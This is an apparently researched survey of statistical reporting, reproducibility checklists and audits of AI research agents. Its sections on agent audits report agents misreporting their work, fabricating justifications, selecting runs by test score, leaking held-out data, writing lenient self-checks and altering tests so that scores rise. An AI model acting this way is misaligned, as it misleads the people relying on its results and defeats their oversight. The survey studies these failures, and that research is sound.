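Some results need no error bar, so low reporting rates don't prove that authors were careless. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on language models that select studies for literature reviews, argues that sampling error is meaningless when a model has classified every abstract for one review and the claim concerns only that review. An interval becomes useful for supporting a claim that one model is generally better than another, or for showing how much a model's answers change when the prompt is repeated.

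Some training runs are too expensive to repeat. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single runs for this reason, but tests whether its trends hold across model sizes and numbers of machines. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) also cites its computing budget. Bouthillier and Varoquaux think cost is the most likely reason for the small number of results per model.

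The computation required is a good explanation for missing training runs, but it doesn't explain well why papers omit intervals over test items, which researchers can calculate from scores they already have. *PaperCritic* reports such intervals from a single run. Significance tests in translation became less common even though free software for them was available throughout the decline. The older ICML papers are further evidence that computation isn't the main cause, since they reported intervals about as rarely as the NIPS papers, although models around 2000 needed far less computation.

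Even a very large effect needs a significance test, because size alone can mislead. Marie and colleagues took one system's translations and replaced a single sentence with a word fragment repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the difference was not statistically significant because the whole drop came from one sentence.

Habit and incentives probably explain much of the underreporting that limited compute does not. Király and colleagues blame a review process that encourages grand claims and, at best, ignores careful comparison. About four in five graph learning papers now report standard deviations, so the practice can become routine. It presumably helps that many graph networks are small enough to train repeatedly.

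## Reproducibility checklists and what they changed

Conferences have tried to improve reporting by requiring authors to complete a checklist when they submit a paper. NeurIPS began requiring one in 2019, the main language processing conferences followed in 2020, and AAAI introduced its own in 2021. A checklist takes organisers little work and lets authors decide how to meet each item. However, it records only what authors state about their paper, and nobody has to rerun the experiments.

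### What counts as a "Yes"

The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions. Authors answer each with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a short justification. Question 7 is about error bars and statistical significance. Under the guidelines, authors should answer "Yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also name the source of the variation, such as the data split or the initial weights, and make clear whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

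Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) answered "Yes" on the checklist for *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*. They used 49 datasets to compare ten methods of predicting when an event such as a death will happen. Their error bars come from five-fold cross-validation, and their main analysis gives Bayesian intervals.

Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) answered "No" to question 7 for *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, explaining that they had averaged results over three seeds but had no error bars, intervals or tests. This is a legitimate answer. The guidelines warn that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "No" to the questions on accurate claims and reproducible experiments, but they give no such warning for question 7. The authors also noted that the results table gives each method's best result across the seeds. Picking the best run inflates a score, and readers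 can't tell by how much without knowing the spread, but the "No" at least alerts them to the problem.

NeurIPS reviewers can't reject a paper just because its code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

The ACL checklist, which the main natural language processing conferences use, has a weaker question on statistics. Authors state whether they report descriptive statistics such as error bars, and whether they make clear if a result is a maximum, an average or a single run. An author who ran the experiment only once can meet the second requirement by saying so.

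### Code sharing after 2019

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist, a policy that expected but did not require code for accepted papers, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce published results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019.

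The checklist may have had little to do with this. The three measures arrived together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. ICML 2019 encouraged authors to submit code but hadn't yet adopted the checklist, and 67% of its accepted papers had code. The remaining difference of about 7 points could come from the checklist, the wording of the code policies or the kinds of paper each conference attracts. Pineau and colleagues write that they have no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of papers.

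There is also reason to doubt some of the checklist answers. About 40% of authors reported providing code with their submission. Reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers, though some reviewers may have overlooked the code. Authors marked error bars "not applicable" for 36% of submissions, but listed theory as the main subject of only 9%.

### Why a rise in "Yes" answers proves little

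Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from four language processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the answers for accepted papers with a sample of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Reporting was higher after the checklist was introduced for eight of the ten items they could compare.

However, researchers checked the 2018 papers by hand, while the later figures are self-reported. Suppose half of all papers include an item, both before and after the checklist. If every author who includes it answers "Yes", but only 71.5% of "Yes" answers are correct, as with code at NeurIPS, then 70% of authors will answer "Yes". Reporting would seem to have risen by 20 percentage points although nothing had changed. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports probably overstate the rates. They also found that the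 answers barely changed from one conference to the next once the checklist was in use.

Papers with more "Yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but the difference was small. On average, the acceptance rate for a "Yes" was 0.9 points above the overall rate of 39.4%. This correlation doesn't show that the checklist improved any paper, because a team with the resources for repeated runs can truthfully tick more boxes and may well write stronger papers anyway.

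Papers with "Yes" for every item were an exception to the pattern, with acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors only wanted to get through the form. Overall, 8.2% of submissions had the same response to every question, including some with every question left blank.

A randomised trial would provide much better evidence. Organisers could give the checklist to a random half of authors before they run their experiments, then have coders who don't know which authors received it count the error bars in all the papers. Medicine has more evidence that checklists work. Pineau and colleagues cite research finding that CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials, made reports more complete.

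### Careless answers

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing completed checklists to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, a leading language processing conference, did so in 2025, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026) studied all 3,214 of them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* Many authors had still been careless, and 15.5% of main-track checklists contained contradictory answers. For example, an author might say that the paper neither used nor created any code, data or models, and then say that it documented them.

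Authors who answer "No" are supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of these explanations in the main track were empty or had at most ten words. Jinnath and Zhao judged them only by length, a crude measure because a short explanation can be good. The questions about experiments had the lowest share of short or empty explanations. A "Yes" can also be hard to verify, since authors often point to the same few sections for unrelated questions. In the worst case, a checklist had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections.

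Checklists can still be useful, and they take only a few minutes to complete. At two conferences in 2021, 77% of reviewers who gave feedback found the checklist at least somewhat useful, although only 34% had found the NeurIPS one useful two years earlier. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that checklists may matter most for researchers writing their first papers, who can learn from them what readers expect. However, an author can answer "Yes" without repeating an experiment, which can take weeks, and reviewers rarely have time to check whether the author repeated it.

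### A language model as checklist assistant

Software could do some of that checking. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) built an assistant for NeurIPS 2024, which they describe in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. It gave GPT-4 the paper and one checklist answer at a time, marked each answer as fine or in need of improvement, and suggested changes. Only a paper's own authors saw its results.

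Volunteers made 234 submissions to the assistant. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to make changes, although their expectations had been higher. Some planned changes were only to the checklist. Fourteen authors planned to improve their justifications, and six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing resources.

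Inaccuracy was the most common complaint, in 20 of 52 comments on problems, and another 14 authors thought the assistant was too strict. It recommended improvements to at least eight of the 15 answers on every checklist, so it gave authors little help in deciding which problems mattered. The trial had no independent verdicts on the answers, so the assistant's detection and false-alarm rates could not be measured.

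Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could game the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in up to three rounds, using the assistant's feedback and leaving the papers unchanged. This works as a negative control because an assistant that judges the paper should give about the same scores when only the justifications change. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o invented a description of hardware that wasn't in the paper and a link to a code repository, and the assistant gave these justifications full marks. If reviewers relied on such a tool, authors could raise their scores by rewriting only the justifications.

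### Agentic Reproducibility Assessment

*ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) presents Agentic Reproducibility Assessment, a system that estimates from a paper's text alone whether someone else could repeat the work. It doesn't run any code or depend on authors' checklist answers.

1. A language model lists the paper's data sources, methods, experiments and results, and links each item to those it depends on.
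2. The model rates how fully the paper describes each item.
3. The system combines these ratings into a content score C between 0 and 1.
4. It calculates a structure score S, also between 0 and 1, from the links. For example, S falls if a results table doesn't follow from any step the paper describes.
5. The overall score is √(C × S).

A paper with thorough descriptions (C = 0.9) but many missing links (S = 0.4) scores 0.6. The formula is meant to prevent a high value for one score from making up for a low value for the other.

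Riehl and colleagues compared the system with human assessments of three collections of papers and reported an accuracy of about 61% on each. The largest collection was 213 articles from *ReScience C*, a journal that publishes attempts to replicate computational research. On these articles, the F1 score was only 0.125, and the system's ratings averaged one level too high on a four-level scale.

The 61% is probably not the share of articles that got the right level. If it were, the other 39% would have to be off by an average of 2.7 levels out of a possible three to produce the reported average error of 1.05. The figures fit better if accuracy was calculated by treating each level as a separate yes-or-no question. Random guessing would then score 62.5%, and 61% would mean the system chose the right level for only about 22% of the articles.

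The results are more encouraging for 50 machine learning papers that already had yes-or-no labels, such as whether the authors shared their code. The system scored 61.7% on these, compared with 43.6% for an older tool. The *ReScience C* comparison is also hard because the human assessments came from people who had tried to repeat the work and met problems that can't be seen in the text. The system's ratings were most inflated for experiments, where such problems are common. Repeated runs gave similar scores, but this shows only that the system is consistent.

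### Controls that the checklists leave out

Even a perfectly honest and complete NeurIPS or ACL checklist would leave most of the errors in a machine learning result untested.

| Evidence | NeurIPS, 2026 | ACL, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Error bars or similar statistics | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperparameters and how authors chose them | Yes | Yes |
| Discarded experiments | Only whether they used extra computing time | No |
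| Equal tuning of baselines | No | No |
| Ablations | No | No |
| Shuffled labels or partial inputs | No | No |
| Untrained networks | No | No |
| A search for overlap between training and test data | No | No |

REFORMS, which Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published in 2024, covers leakage directly. It has 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in fields such as medicine and political science. Authors have to explain how they kept training and test data separate, how they dealt with duplicates and related cases, and why each input is legitimate for the task. Writing this down could help a researcher notice that using a blood-pressure drug as an input gives away a diagnosis of hypertension. But authors can answer with an argument instead of an experiment, so a researcher who has missed a leak can sincerely argue that there isn't one.

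A checklist could require a number instead of a tick. If authors had to enter their model's score on shuffled labels, they would have to run the test, mark it as not applicable, or make up a result. Making up a score is much more serious than ticking a box without thinking, and anyone with the code and data could check the score.

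## Audits of whether AI research agents run controls

A survey of papers can only count the controls that authors report. An AI research agent can leave a trace, a fuller record that auditors can use to work out which experiments it ran. Ding and colleagues found that most research systems don't come with public traces, so auditors usually have to run the agents themselves.

An audit can show whether an agent checks its work unprompted only if the instructions don't ask for those checks, such as repeated runs. If the instructions require repeated runs and the agent skips them, it has failed to follow instructions, and the audit can't show what it would have done unprompted.

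### Agents without instructions to run controls

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The agents had to train a classifier to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The prompts included a best known score and code for loading the data. The researchers had flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random without telling the agents. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would therefore score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that test labels had leaked into training.

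Agent Laboratory exceeded this ceiling in one of its 20 runs, by one percentage point. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it in five of 20, scoring 100% in three of them. The researchers found that the agents had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, which might not contain the flipped labels. They found no training on test data. Some of the agents' papers didn't disclose the changes to the dataset, so readers would have taken the scores for results on the original test.

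Comparing scores with the ceiling can miss milder leakage. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60%, so a leak could have raised those scores by several points without bringing them up to the ceiling.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues found that test scores did influence which results the systems pursued. They gave each system five versions of a project, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen as before. In 200 trials, The AI Scientist v2 chose the version with the best training and validation scores 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It never chose the worst version before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose the best version 78.5% of the time before the reversal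 and 43.5% after it.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined agents' reasoning in more than 25,000 runs. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120b, all now superseded, and worked on tasks in eight areas, only one of which was machine learning. Agents stated a hypothesis without running an experiment designed to test it in 53% of traces, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%. The rate of untested claims was higher (63%) on tasks such as working out a molecule's structure, so routine tasks that hardly need a hypothesis don't explain these figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the traces, so the rates also depend on its accuracy.

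More recent models did better in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which the AI company Prime Intellect published in August 2026. The agents had to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss in as few steps as possible. The study included 153 agent runs with 18 models, and the longest lasted eight days. The rulebook's estimate of how much the loss varies between training runs was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agents measured this variation themselves instead of relying on the estimate, and most of those runs were among the better performers.

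In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that rerunning the same program with the same seed gives a different loss, a fact deliberately left out of the rulebook. This noise is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so agents that knew of it could detect smaller differences by pairing runs that used the same seed.

These counts come closest to measuring how often agents run a control unprompted. They may not carry over to other controls, because knowing the noise level helps an agent waste less time on false leads and find real improvements sooner. A shuffled-label test doesn't help an agent raise its score in this way. The audits' headline figures don't include separate rates for shuffled labels, untrained networks or re-run baselines.

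Prime Intellect also describes stronger models running ablations unprompted. After each change, these models re-tested the parts of their program and removed those that no longer helped. Weaker models gave up on whole families of ideas after one seed, or mistook their own bugs for evidence against an idea. To claim a record, however, every agent had to confirm its result by training on eight fixed seeds and reaching an average loss of 3.27859, slightly below the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect had tightened its rules after agents in earlier runs exploited the number of samples to pass the significance test.

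In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a less well-defined task. Agents had to investigate the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. They ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks without human help. One agent compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's own main claim. The other looked into a replication that seemed to reverse its conclusion and found a statistical error. Not all the checks were spontaneous, since the agents ran some experiments in response to criticism from AI reviewers they had been instructed to consult.

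The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which might have made them harsher, but their objections were specific. One agent had tested a few signals for detecting a change in the data and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Robustness checks that only repeat a narrow experiment under slightly different conditions can't fix such a problem.

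### Agents with written instructions

An agent may not run the comparison in its written plan. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) made four attempts at autonomous machine learning research, three of which failed, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude models for coding. In one failed attempt, training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, and the coding agent replaced the planned combination of two specific methods with a simpler, standard design. In another, an error in a baseline led the agent to simplify the program repeatedly instead of finding the cause. A comparison from such a run may look complete even though it no longer tests the original idea.

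In a larger audit, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents each wrote 39 papers on 13 topics in computer science. The researchers gave the agents guidelines to include at least two baselines with equal tuning, ablate every new component, avoid leakage, and use the test set only once. The researchers then compared each paper with its code and logs.

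| Share of papers with the problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts the stored results or code | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Work diverges from the plan, such as a missing ablation | 21% | 18% | 33% |

The third row may overstate how often agents ignored instructions. The guidelines recommended one fixed seed, yet the audit counted a single seed as a possible sign of an underpowered experiment, along with a single small dataset and a single model size. Limited hardware doesn't seem to be the main cause, because review scores for Codex didn't improve when it repeated some topics on faster processors (4.26 compared with 4.51). All three agents tended to choose older baselines, even when their papers cited newer ones.

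Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) set the strictest rules, in *Into the Unknown*. They asked scientists, mostly from American national laboratories, for unpublished ideas for following up 15 of their own papers, and nine models attempted all 15. The task descriptions stated the rules of conduct in advance, including that every number in the agent's paper must trace to a log entry. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted each one up to five times to let it improve its work. GPT-6 Astra then judged the papers, code and logs.

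| Model | Papers that passed every integrity rule (of 15) | Share of integrity rules passed | Papers with numbers that contradict the records | Papers that used held-out data in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 12 | 4 |
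| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 14 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 2 |

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. One broken rule was enough to fail, but 104 would still have failed if they had needed to pass only 90% of the rules. The judge found false claims of completed work in 68 papers. In 23, it found that the agent had used held-out data during development, a form of leakage that the other audits rarely measure in finished work. None of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check met all the scientists' requirements for completeness and content.

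Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of model at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a script to check that every experiment had finished, but based the script on this incomplete schedule instead of the original plan. As a result, the script reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.

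### Missing controls and false numbers

An agent can report every number honestly and still leave out a necessary control. In the clearest example, Codex, only two of 39 papers contradicted their stored results or code, but 16 had underpowered experiments. Codex openly described many of its papers as pilot studies, and a reader can see that such a study is small and discount it. Some of Kimi Code's papers reported baselines that the agent had never run. These false numbers hid the gap, because readers would have thought that the comparison existed.

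Agents can report false numbers without inventing them. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers back to the agents' files. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source in the files, but the agents may have calculated them without saving them. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that about 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

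Some of these errors make the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, papers presented a single seed's result as the average over several, or credited a baseline's result to the new method. The original judge found similar problems in descriptions of the work, such as a paper that claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. This discrepancy is minor compared with presenting a single run as an average.

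A search of an agent's files for each reported value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because files with thousands of results often contain the same value by coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. However, it certified only about a third of the numbers people could trace, so its failure to certify a number is weak evidence of an error.

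A number can be misleading even when it comes from the right run, if the agent chose that run because of its result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another study, *InnovationEval*, in which agents repeated almost identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. These results would pass a check that traces numbers to their source, so an auditor also needs to know how many runs the agent discarded.

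### How well automated auditors detect flaws

Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find flaws in agents' projects. They looked at leakage, selection by test score, misuse of metrics and poor choice of benchmarks, using 200 projects for each flaw, half of which had it. They planted some of the flaws themselves. The model did little better than guessing when it had only a project's paper.

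| Material | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

If 300 of 1,000 projects were flawed, 29% of those that passed an audit of the paper alone would be flawed, almost the same as the 30% before the audit. If the auditor also had the logs and code, the share would fall to 12%. This auditor would flag 235 flawed projects and 210 sound ones, so someone would still have to investigate each warning.

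Polished writing can also mislead an auditor that sees only the paper. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic reviewer that reads only the manuscript. It gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, about the same as its average for human submissions to a leading conference (5.42). When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points.

The share of papers that pass also depends heavily on the judge. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers in *Into the Unknown* and also wrote the most successful ones, so it might have favoured its own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers under the same rules, and it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The 114 failures are therefore best read as one judge's count. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's models highest as a group, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation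 for those models' lead.

### Newer models and better scaffolds

The audits used different tasks and rules, so their rates can't be combined into a trend and don't show that newer models were less honest. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, 31% of papers by Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted its stored results or code. In *Into the Unknown*, reported numbers contradicted the models' records in 80% of papers by Opus 4.8 and 93% by Opus 5, both newer models.

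Comparisons within *Into the Unknown* are fairer, and the newest models do better in them. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol on six of 15, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.14 if the papers are treated as independent). The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is clearer in the share of rules passed, which was 59.5% for Opus 5 and 90.4% for Opus 5.5. These rates measure honest and accurate reporting, though, and a model can report accurately without choosing better controls.

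Each pair of models used the same scaffold, so the model is the more likely explanation for the improvement. Running time doesn't explain it either. Longer runs had lower integrity scores overall, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no clear relationship once they accounted for the agent and the task.

Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the model mattered more than the scaffold. In their statistical analysis of what predicts success on a task, the model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, which differed in how the model called its tools. Neither scaffold forced the model to repeat an experiment or hid test scores from it, so the 1.5% doesn't measure what such features could achieve.

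Prime Intellect's results fit the same pattern. Kimi K3 reached the target in 2,930 steps with one scaffold and 2,974 with another. This 44-step gap is smaller than the typical difference after 24 hours between two runs with the same model and scaffold, which is about 54 steps. With a third scaffold, the best runs of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 292 steps apart. These figures measure success at the task, not whether the agents ran controls, and the best runs lasted different lengths of time.

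Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their case studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and found a dataset with a real change over time or place, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It still ran underpowered experiments and made no new contribution. The researchers changed the model and the scaffold together, so they can't say which caused the improvements. The remaining faults occurred with more than one combination of model and scaffold.

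However, a scaffold can determine whether a particular control happens. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both show test scores to the component that chooses between experiments, so the model can use them to select. A developer can prevent this by withholding the scores until the choice is final. Prime Intellect's script likewise ran all eight confirmation seeds for every record claim, so repeating the run did not depend on the model's choice.

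## Research systems that run controls by default

Some research systems run controls as a fixed stage of the work instead of leaving them to the agent. Such systems are still rare. Ding and colleagues found that few research agents check whether an experiment's design can answer the question, and almost none include independent checks for confounds.

### Baselines and ablations as a fixed stage

*The Agentic Scientist* describes a Sakana AI system that searches for a better program and then studies why that program is better.

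1. The system adds extra measurements to the winning program, to allow detailed comparisons later.
2. An agent reads the differences in code between the winner and the starting program. It proposes baselines and ablations, each with a hypothesis and a plan.
3. A separate agent rejects proposals that are irrelevant, infeasible or change more than one thing.
4. An agent makes each approved change in its own workspace and scores the result alongside the unchanged winner and the starting program.
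5. The system can repeat the runs with several seeds and combine the scores.

In one case study, the system had to improve a network that turns each part of a long document into a small set of added weights for a language model. The model then had to recall one of up to four numbers hidden in the document. Redesigning the network or adding training objectives never brought accuracy above 51.7%. Letting the question determine how the sets of weights are combined raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%. Someone who saw only the final score could have credited the wrong change.

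The paper's experiments on the system itself vary the number of parallel agents and the memory they share, but don't switch off the control stage, so they don't measure how many wrong explanations it prevents. Some overstated claims also got through. In a paper written with a development version, human researchers added statistical tests and then changed a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to say that the two perform on par.

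The system also checks each attempt against a written list of criteria. This check can catch only violations that someone thought to list. In a study on training a model to solve math problems, agents in two of three Kimi K3 runs changed the test instead of the training. They scored the majority vote of several answers, while the baseline was scored on a single answer. This inflated the validation score, but no criterion covered it, and the researchers discovered it only when they audited the programs by hand.

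*OmniScientist* (2026) requires at least four analyses, including controls such as baselines or ablations, and has a program check the results at the end. The program confirms that the experiments ran, looks for leakage, and requires the headline result to come from a primary test rather than one the agent added afterwards. It also counts every test the agent attempted, which addresses selective reporting, a problem that an ablation can't detect.

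### Whether an experiment still tests the claim

An agent reproducing a published paper can run every planned comparison but change the method so much that it no longer resembles the original. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ABE-Ralph, a system built to detect this. It starts with a contract that lists the paper's claims, the required components, the data, the baselines, the metrics and the computing budget. The agent then works through eight steps, including finding the real dataset, doing a trial run on five to ten examples and doing the main run. If the program runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink them.

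Three checks follow. One compares the numbers with the paper's and requires the new method to be on the same side of the baseline as in the paper. Another compares the code and logs with the paper's hypotheses. The last parses the code to confirm that it contains the required components.

Of 30 runs, 13 passed all three checks. In 16 runs the agent left the experiment incomplete, in six it quietly changed the set-up, and in five it replaced the core method. For example, when a text generator failed to compile, one agent substituted a lookup of exact matches, which reached the expected scores without any training. In four runs the code was faithful, but the experiment was so small that the paper's conclusion reversed. Two runs had correct numbers under unexpected names, so those alarms were scientifically false. Nobody judged the runs independently, so ABE-Ralph's detection and false-alarm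 rates are unknown.

Yu and colleagues also gave other agents the contract as instructions, without enforcing it. ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100 overall, compared with 51.0 for Claude Code. For agreement with the original method, they scored 90 and 78, respectively. This is useful evidence that enforcement helps beyond instructions alone, but the systems also differed in other ways, and reliability and completeness make up more than half of the overall score.

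Yu and colleagues then removed ABE-Ralph's checks one at a time. The average score dropped by 5.5 points without the check on hypotheses, 1.6 without the check on components, and 0.7 without the check on numbers. The small effect of the check on numbers makes sense, because an agent that takes a shortcut can still produce plausible numbers.

### An inconclusive verdict on a good result

The clearest example of agents acting on a failed control comes from physics. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), agents studied how a diamond responds to sequences of microwave pulses. They derived a rule that predicts the response to new sequences from a limited number of calibration measurements.

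One agent, acting as principal investigator, rejected the first experimental design because ordinary interpolation could predict the same four responses as the rule, so a correct prediction wouldn't have favoured the rule over interpolation. In the revised design, the rule predicted a nonzero contrast between the four responses, while interpolation predicted zero. The agent then fixed ten accuracy criteria and a set of controls before measurements began. One control shifted the phase of every pulse by the same amount, which should leave the signal unchanged. Any run that failed a control would count as inconclusive.

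The first run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed the phase controls, and the principal investigator classified it as inconclusive. Another agent traced the failure to drift. The signal had risen 7.6% over the morning and jumped another 2.9% when someone switched on the lights. The agents changed the timing and order of the measurements but kept the criteria. After one pilot failed and another passed, a new six-hour run met every criterion and passed every control. The measured contrast was 40.0 ± 0.4, close to the predicted 39.7 ± 1.3.

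The agents had agreed in advance what a failed control would mean, which left little room for a more favourable verdict. The study therefore shows that agents can keep to a preset rule when it goes against an attractive result. It didn't include a comparison without the rule, so it can't show what the agents would have concluded otherwise.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) presents a platform for brain imaging research and reports a similar case with a shuffled-label test. Three of four data sources pointed in the expected direction, but the test, fixed beforehand, gave p = 0.13 with 99,999 shuffles, or 0.40 after correction for multiple tests. The platform recorded the hypothesis as unsupported. The researchers also ran sessions without the platform, but these used different prompts and budgets, so their results can't be compared with the platform's.

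### Comparisons with and without enforcement

*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Its system allows a claim into a paper only if the claim belongs to a stated research question and a script, called the evidence gate, finds the required evidence files. Agents wrote reports on 16 research tasks, with three runs per task. Compared with an ordinary prompt, the full system lowered the share of unsupported claims by 8.4 percentage points, from about 13.3% to 4.9%. Removing only the evidence gate raised the share by 5.4 points, and removing only the final audit raised it by 5.8.

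The evidence is weaker than it looks from these figures. A test that compared the conditions task by task gave p = 0.08, and all runs used one model. The script that scored the reports counted a claim as supported if it could find a trail to evidence, which is also what the gates require. Xia and Wang warn that gates can turn into paperwork, and they didn't test whether a simple checklist would work as well.

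*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) makes an agent record a probability for each hypothesis. Only validated evidence can change this probability, and the agent may call a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. The paper compares this agent with a planning agent that uses the same model, with three runs of each. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests but never updated a stated belief, while the agent with the protocol updated its beliefs regularly. Some of this difference comes from the setup, since only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was refuted. The agent may have guessed well, or it may have tested the hypotheses it favoured too leniently, which rules of this kind can't prevent.

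Instructing a system to run controls may achieve little on its own. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested whether several systems could rediscover the withheld findings of three papers. A system based on OpenAI's Codex, given detailed instructions to use baselines, controls, held-out data and adversarial audits, recovered 15.4% of the findings. Station, in which six agents choose their own research directions, recovered 62.7%. The systems used different models and organised the work differently, so the controls probably didn't cause the low score. The measure also rewards true findings without penalising false ones.

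Station's agents had to stop regularly and review their work from the perspective of an outside expert. Some reviews were meant to catch overclaiming, and others to discourage endless diagnostics. A supervising agent also held them to a chosen direction. Removing the reviews and the supervisor together lowered recovery on one task from 75.8% to 57.9%.

None of these studies measures whether enforced controls reduce the number of wrong conclusions. To find out, researchers could plant known flaws in half of a set of projects, run every project with and without the controls, and count the false claims in the final papers.

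### Falsification first and preregistration

Fa and Culjak propose treating a result as incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. An agent would suggest other explanations for its result and run the tests most likely to disprove its conclusion. Authors would submit an analysis that others can run, and reviewers would use agents to look for flaws in it.

POPPER designs a series of tests for a hypothesis and converts each p-value into an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. If an agent multiplies the e-values of successive tests and accepts a hypothesis only when the product reaches 20, chance will lead it to accept at most 5% of false hypotheses, however many tests it runs. This limits errors due to chance but not errors due to unsuitable tests. In one case, POPPER wrongly treated a real statistical association for a gene as evidence of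 regulation.

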